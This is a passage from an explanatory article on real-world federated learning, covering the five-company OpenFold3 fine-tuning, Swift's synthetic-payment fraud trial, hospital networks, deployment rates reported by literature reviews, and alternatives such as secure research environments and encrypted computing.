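Owkin, a French company that uses AI in drug research, has raised far more money than any of these. The drug company Sanofi alone invested $180 million in it in 2021. But Owkin also develops drugs and diagnostic tests, so the investment is a poor measure of demand for federated learning.

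### Five drug companies train one model

Apheris has published the most detailed results of any vendor here. They cover co-folding models, which predict the 3D shape a protein and another molecule form when they bind. Chemists use these predictions to design drugs that fit their targets.

The best-known such model, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, was trained on a public archive that now holds more than 240,000 protein structures. Only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have determined many more structures in their own laboratories and keep them secret.

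AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began the project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, as Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced. Together they fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open model, with help from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. They had 20,167 private structures, enough to roughly triple the drug-related data available for training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results on 1,056 private structures held out from training:

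| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Contact area between protein and molecule predicted well | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Molecule placed correctly | 28.9% | 46.8% |

"Correctly" means within 2 ångströms, somewhat more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

The improvement of nearly 18 points in placement overstates what the companies gained, because other public models were already better than OpenFold3. The federated model led the strongest public model tested by 10 points on placement and 11 on the contact area, though it still put more than half the molecules in the wrong place. With 1,056 structures, chance would shift each score by about 3 points either way, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance unless a few proteins account for many of the structures. The test set is also far larger than the 24 test images in Sherpa.ai's collagen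 study.

The federated model also beat every model tuned on a single company's data. Apheris' overview gives no margin for this comparison, which would matter most to a company deciding whether to join. Apheris sells the software and reports its own results, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the structures are private.

Apheris says it attacks its trained models to check that they don't leak private data or let anyone reverse-engineer it, but its overview doesn't include any results.

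### What it took to run

The companies went from the first federated training run to a finished model in under ten weeks. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains how much had to be in place first.

Each company had prepared its structures by its own conventions, so the five had to agree on a common format, quality thresholds and rules for which structures to include. They also needed a way to split the data blindly into training and test sets. Otherwise one company might train on a structure that another was using as a test, which would inflate the score. Nobody could inspect all the data centrally, so each company checked its own and the scientists settled discrepancies through discussion.

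Every company's security department then had to approve the software before staff installed it. The companies' networks allowed only outgoing connections. The companies set aside 80 graphics processors, 16 each, for the same period of about a month.

They had to run together because the server waited for all five updates before averaging. Apheris chose this method so that every company would contribute equally and a faster one would not dominate the model. The drawback is that the slowest site sets the pace. If one company takes 24 seconds longer than the others, 500 rounds take an extra

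500 × 24 s = 12,000 s, or 3 hours 20 minutes

while the other four companies' processors stand idle. If one site fails, everyone stops.

The nodes averaged their models after every ten training steps, each covering eight batches, because sending an update of about 2 GB after every batch would have been too slow. Apheris gives the network limit as 10 "mb/s". If that means megabytes, one update took more than three minutes to send. During early tests, the engineers found that FLARE used a little more of the server's memory each round, until the operating system shut it down. They contributed a fix to the free version.

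This project was well funded, and the companies had large computing budgets and, according to Apheris, similar amounts of data (several thousand structures each). A group of hospitals would have to do much of the same work with fewer engineers.

Three of the collaboration's original five members, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, are now working with AstraZeneca on a second project, which uses laboratory measurements as well as structures to predict how strongly molecules bind to their targets. Their decision to join again is better evidence of usefulness than another customer's name would be. Astex and Takeda are not among the second project's four founders, but this may only reflect different priorities, since members choose each project separately.

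Other networks in drug discovery publish less. The AI Summit Series' *Federated Intelligence* (2026), a promotional page for a webinar, reports that Eli Lilly's TuneLab network has more than 100 members, but not how many of them contribute data to training.

### A fraud trial with artificial payments

Banks have a strong reason to train models together, because criminals move money through several banks and each bank sees only part of the route. In an early announcement, Swift named BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Intesa Sanpaolo among ten institutions that would test federated learning. Dave and Santhanagopalan described Google's part in the project in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (December 2024). Rhino supplied the federated-learning platform and the consulting firm Capgemini handled integration, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift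 Partner on AI Model Training*. The design included secure aggregation.

By September 2025 the group had grown to 13 institutions. Swift (2025) reported that, in a trial using ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was "twice as effective" at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

That result is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If 1,000 of the payments were fraudulent, the single-bank model could have found 100 and the shared one 200, or they could have found 450 and 900. Swift's announcement also omits the number of honest payments that each model flagged. A bank could catch twice as many frauds by flagging many more payments, but its investigators would have to check them all.

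The artificial data is a bigger limitation. Whoever generates the payments decides what fraud looks like and how it spreads between banks. If many of the invented schemes cross several banks, a shared model is bound to do well. Real criminals also change their methods once a bank starts to block them. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much real fraud the 13 institutions would catch, though it is good evidence that they can connect their systems and train one model.

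Swift planned to recruit more participants and then repeat the tests with real transactions. It does not appear to have published results from that second phase.

In a second experiment in the same project, banks checked one another's intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time without revealing the underlying data. A bank that mainly wants to know whether other banks already suspect an account could use such a system instead of joint training.

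### Hospital networks

Rhino's co-founder Dayan led one of the largest hospital projects, which reported its results in 2021. Twenty institutions around the world trained a model that used chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The shared model's AUC, averaged over the sites, was 16% higher than that of the models each institution had trained alone. The research project did not put the model into routine care.

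A more recent commercial example comes from a Rhino Federated Computing case study about a drug company that wanted to train a model on patient records and OCT images, which are usually scans of the back of the eye. Several hospitals made their data available in a common format, and outside specialists labelled the images while they remained on the hospitals' networks. The project has no published measure of success.

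In this arrangement, the drug company gets the model and the hospitals supply the data, whereas the NIH and University College London both wanted the same model. The contract therefore has to give the hospitals something else in return, such as payment or access to the results.

### How often medical research reaches real use

Most medical research on federated learning uses simulated federations, as Sherpa.ai's pneumonia and language-model studies did. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and Liu, 2024) reviewed 612 articles published up to August 2023 and found real-life applications in 5.2% of them. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) counted 25 genuine deployments among 772 papers, and *Federated learning in cancer imaging* found six among 68 papers.

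| Review | Papers | Real deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | 612 | about 32 | 5.2% |
| Pitsik and colleagues | 772 | 25 | 3.2% |
| *Federated learning in cancer imaging* | 68 | 6 | 8.8% |

The fall from 5.2% to 3.2% does not mean that hospitals are giving up on federated learning. Pitsik and colleagues found fewer deployments even though their search ran almost three years longer, so the two teams must have searched different journals or defined real use differently. Simulations are also much quicker to publish, and a surge of them can lower the share of deployments even if deployments are increasing. Companies that use federated learning privately may publish nothing.

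Still, the reviews agree that real use is rare. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found that nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites, which is more encouraging, but such data can all be stored on one researcher's computer. Only six of the 22 tested the model on a site left out of training or on other outside data, and none explicitly reported whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. An earlier review, *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (2024), judged the vast majority of methods unfit for clinical use because of design flaws or biases, including problems with privacy and performance on new data.

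Privacy protection is also often limited. In 36 of the 68 cancer-imaging studies, the only privacy measure was keeping the records where they were, which provides no specific defence against leaks from model updates. Seven studies used differential privacy and six used homomorphic encryption.

Pitsik and colleagues report that where hospitals did deploy federated learning, accuracy was generally close to that of centralised training. They conclude that infrastructure and organisation limit the field more than the algorithms do. The obstacles they name include complicated infrastructure, differences between sites' data, incomplete labels and unvalidated privacy measures. Apheris' account of its five-company project supports their conclusion, since much of the work it describes went into formats, approvals and scheduling.

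Unequal benefit is harder to fix with better software. A small site usually gains more than a large one, as in the collagen study, while the large site bears similar installation costs and may see little improvement. Competitors also need to agree on who owns the resulting model. Under the contract for Apheris' network, the companies that helped train a model own its final weights, and companies that didn't take part don't get them.

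### When another method works better

If the law and the data holders allow pooling, a secure research environment is often a better choice than federated learning. A trusted body, usually a public one, holds the combined records on its own computers. Approved analysts log in to work on them, and staff check any results before releasing them. Analysts can see when one hospital records weight in pounds or when two hospitals define a diagnosis differently, problems that the five drug companies had to find through meetings and local checks.

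Pooling data also avoids the cases where federated training does not perform well enough. Diniz and colleagues treated a score of 0.80 as the minimum for clinical use, and in up to 18% of their comparisons centralised training reached it when decentralised training did not. For a rare disease with few cases anywhere, that difference could determine whether the model is usable. Federated learning is the better option when the participants have no single body they all trust, as with rival drug companies, or when records cannot cross a border.

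Organisations that won't let anyone see their records could pool them on trusted hardware, where even the machine's owner cannot read them. Training then happens in one place, without client drift or waiting for the slowest site. The bank and insurer in the vertical examples could join their columns on that hardware and train an ordinary model, avoiding the exchanges that vertical training requires. But the records still leave both companies, though encrypted, so a hospital whose rules forbid that could not use this method.

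An organisation can also rent a cloud service that uses homomorphic encryption. *Niobium launches encrypted cloud platform for private AI* (Salivio, 2026) describes one, in private beta in April 2026, that lets customers keep the decryption keys. Calculating on encrypted data is so slow that it suits running a small model far better than training a large one. An organisation that has enough data but lacks computers might prefer such a service to federated learning, which requires computing power at every node.

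Synthetic data works best for building and testing software. A generator learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial ones, which developers can use without waiting months for access to patient files. Swift's first phase was a reasonable use of artificial data because it let the banks test whether their systems worked together before risking real payments. Synthetic data is a weaker substitute for real records when training the final model. If the real records include only a few unusual patients, the generator may omit them, which loses the cases that matter, or copy them so closely that it exposes them. Federated learning trains on the real records, so it is the better method when organizations collaborate to learn from rare cases.

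An organisation with plenty of data can also tune a model alone. In October 2026 Apheris launched Foundry, which lets a drug company test and fine-tune models on its own data without joining a federated network. Tuning alone requires no partners, contracts between rivals or shared timetable, and no model updates leave the company. It is the better choice when the task is specific to one organisation, or when a new public model is likely to appear before partners could agree on terms. Members of an Apheris network can also take the shared model and tune it further on their own structures.
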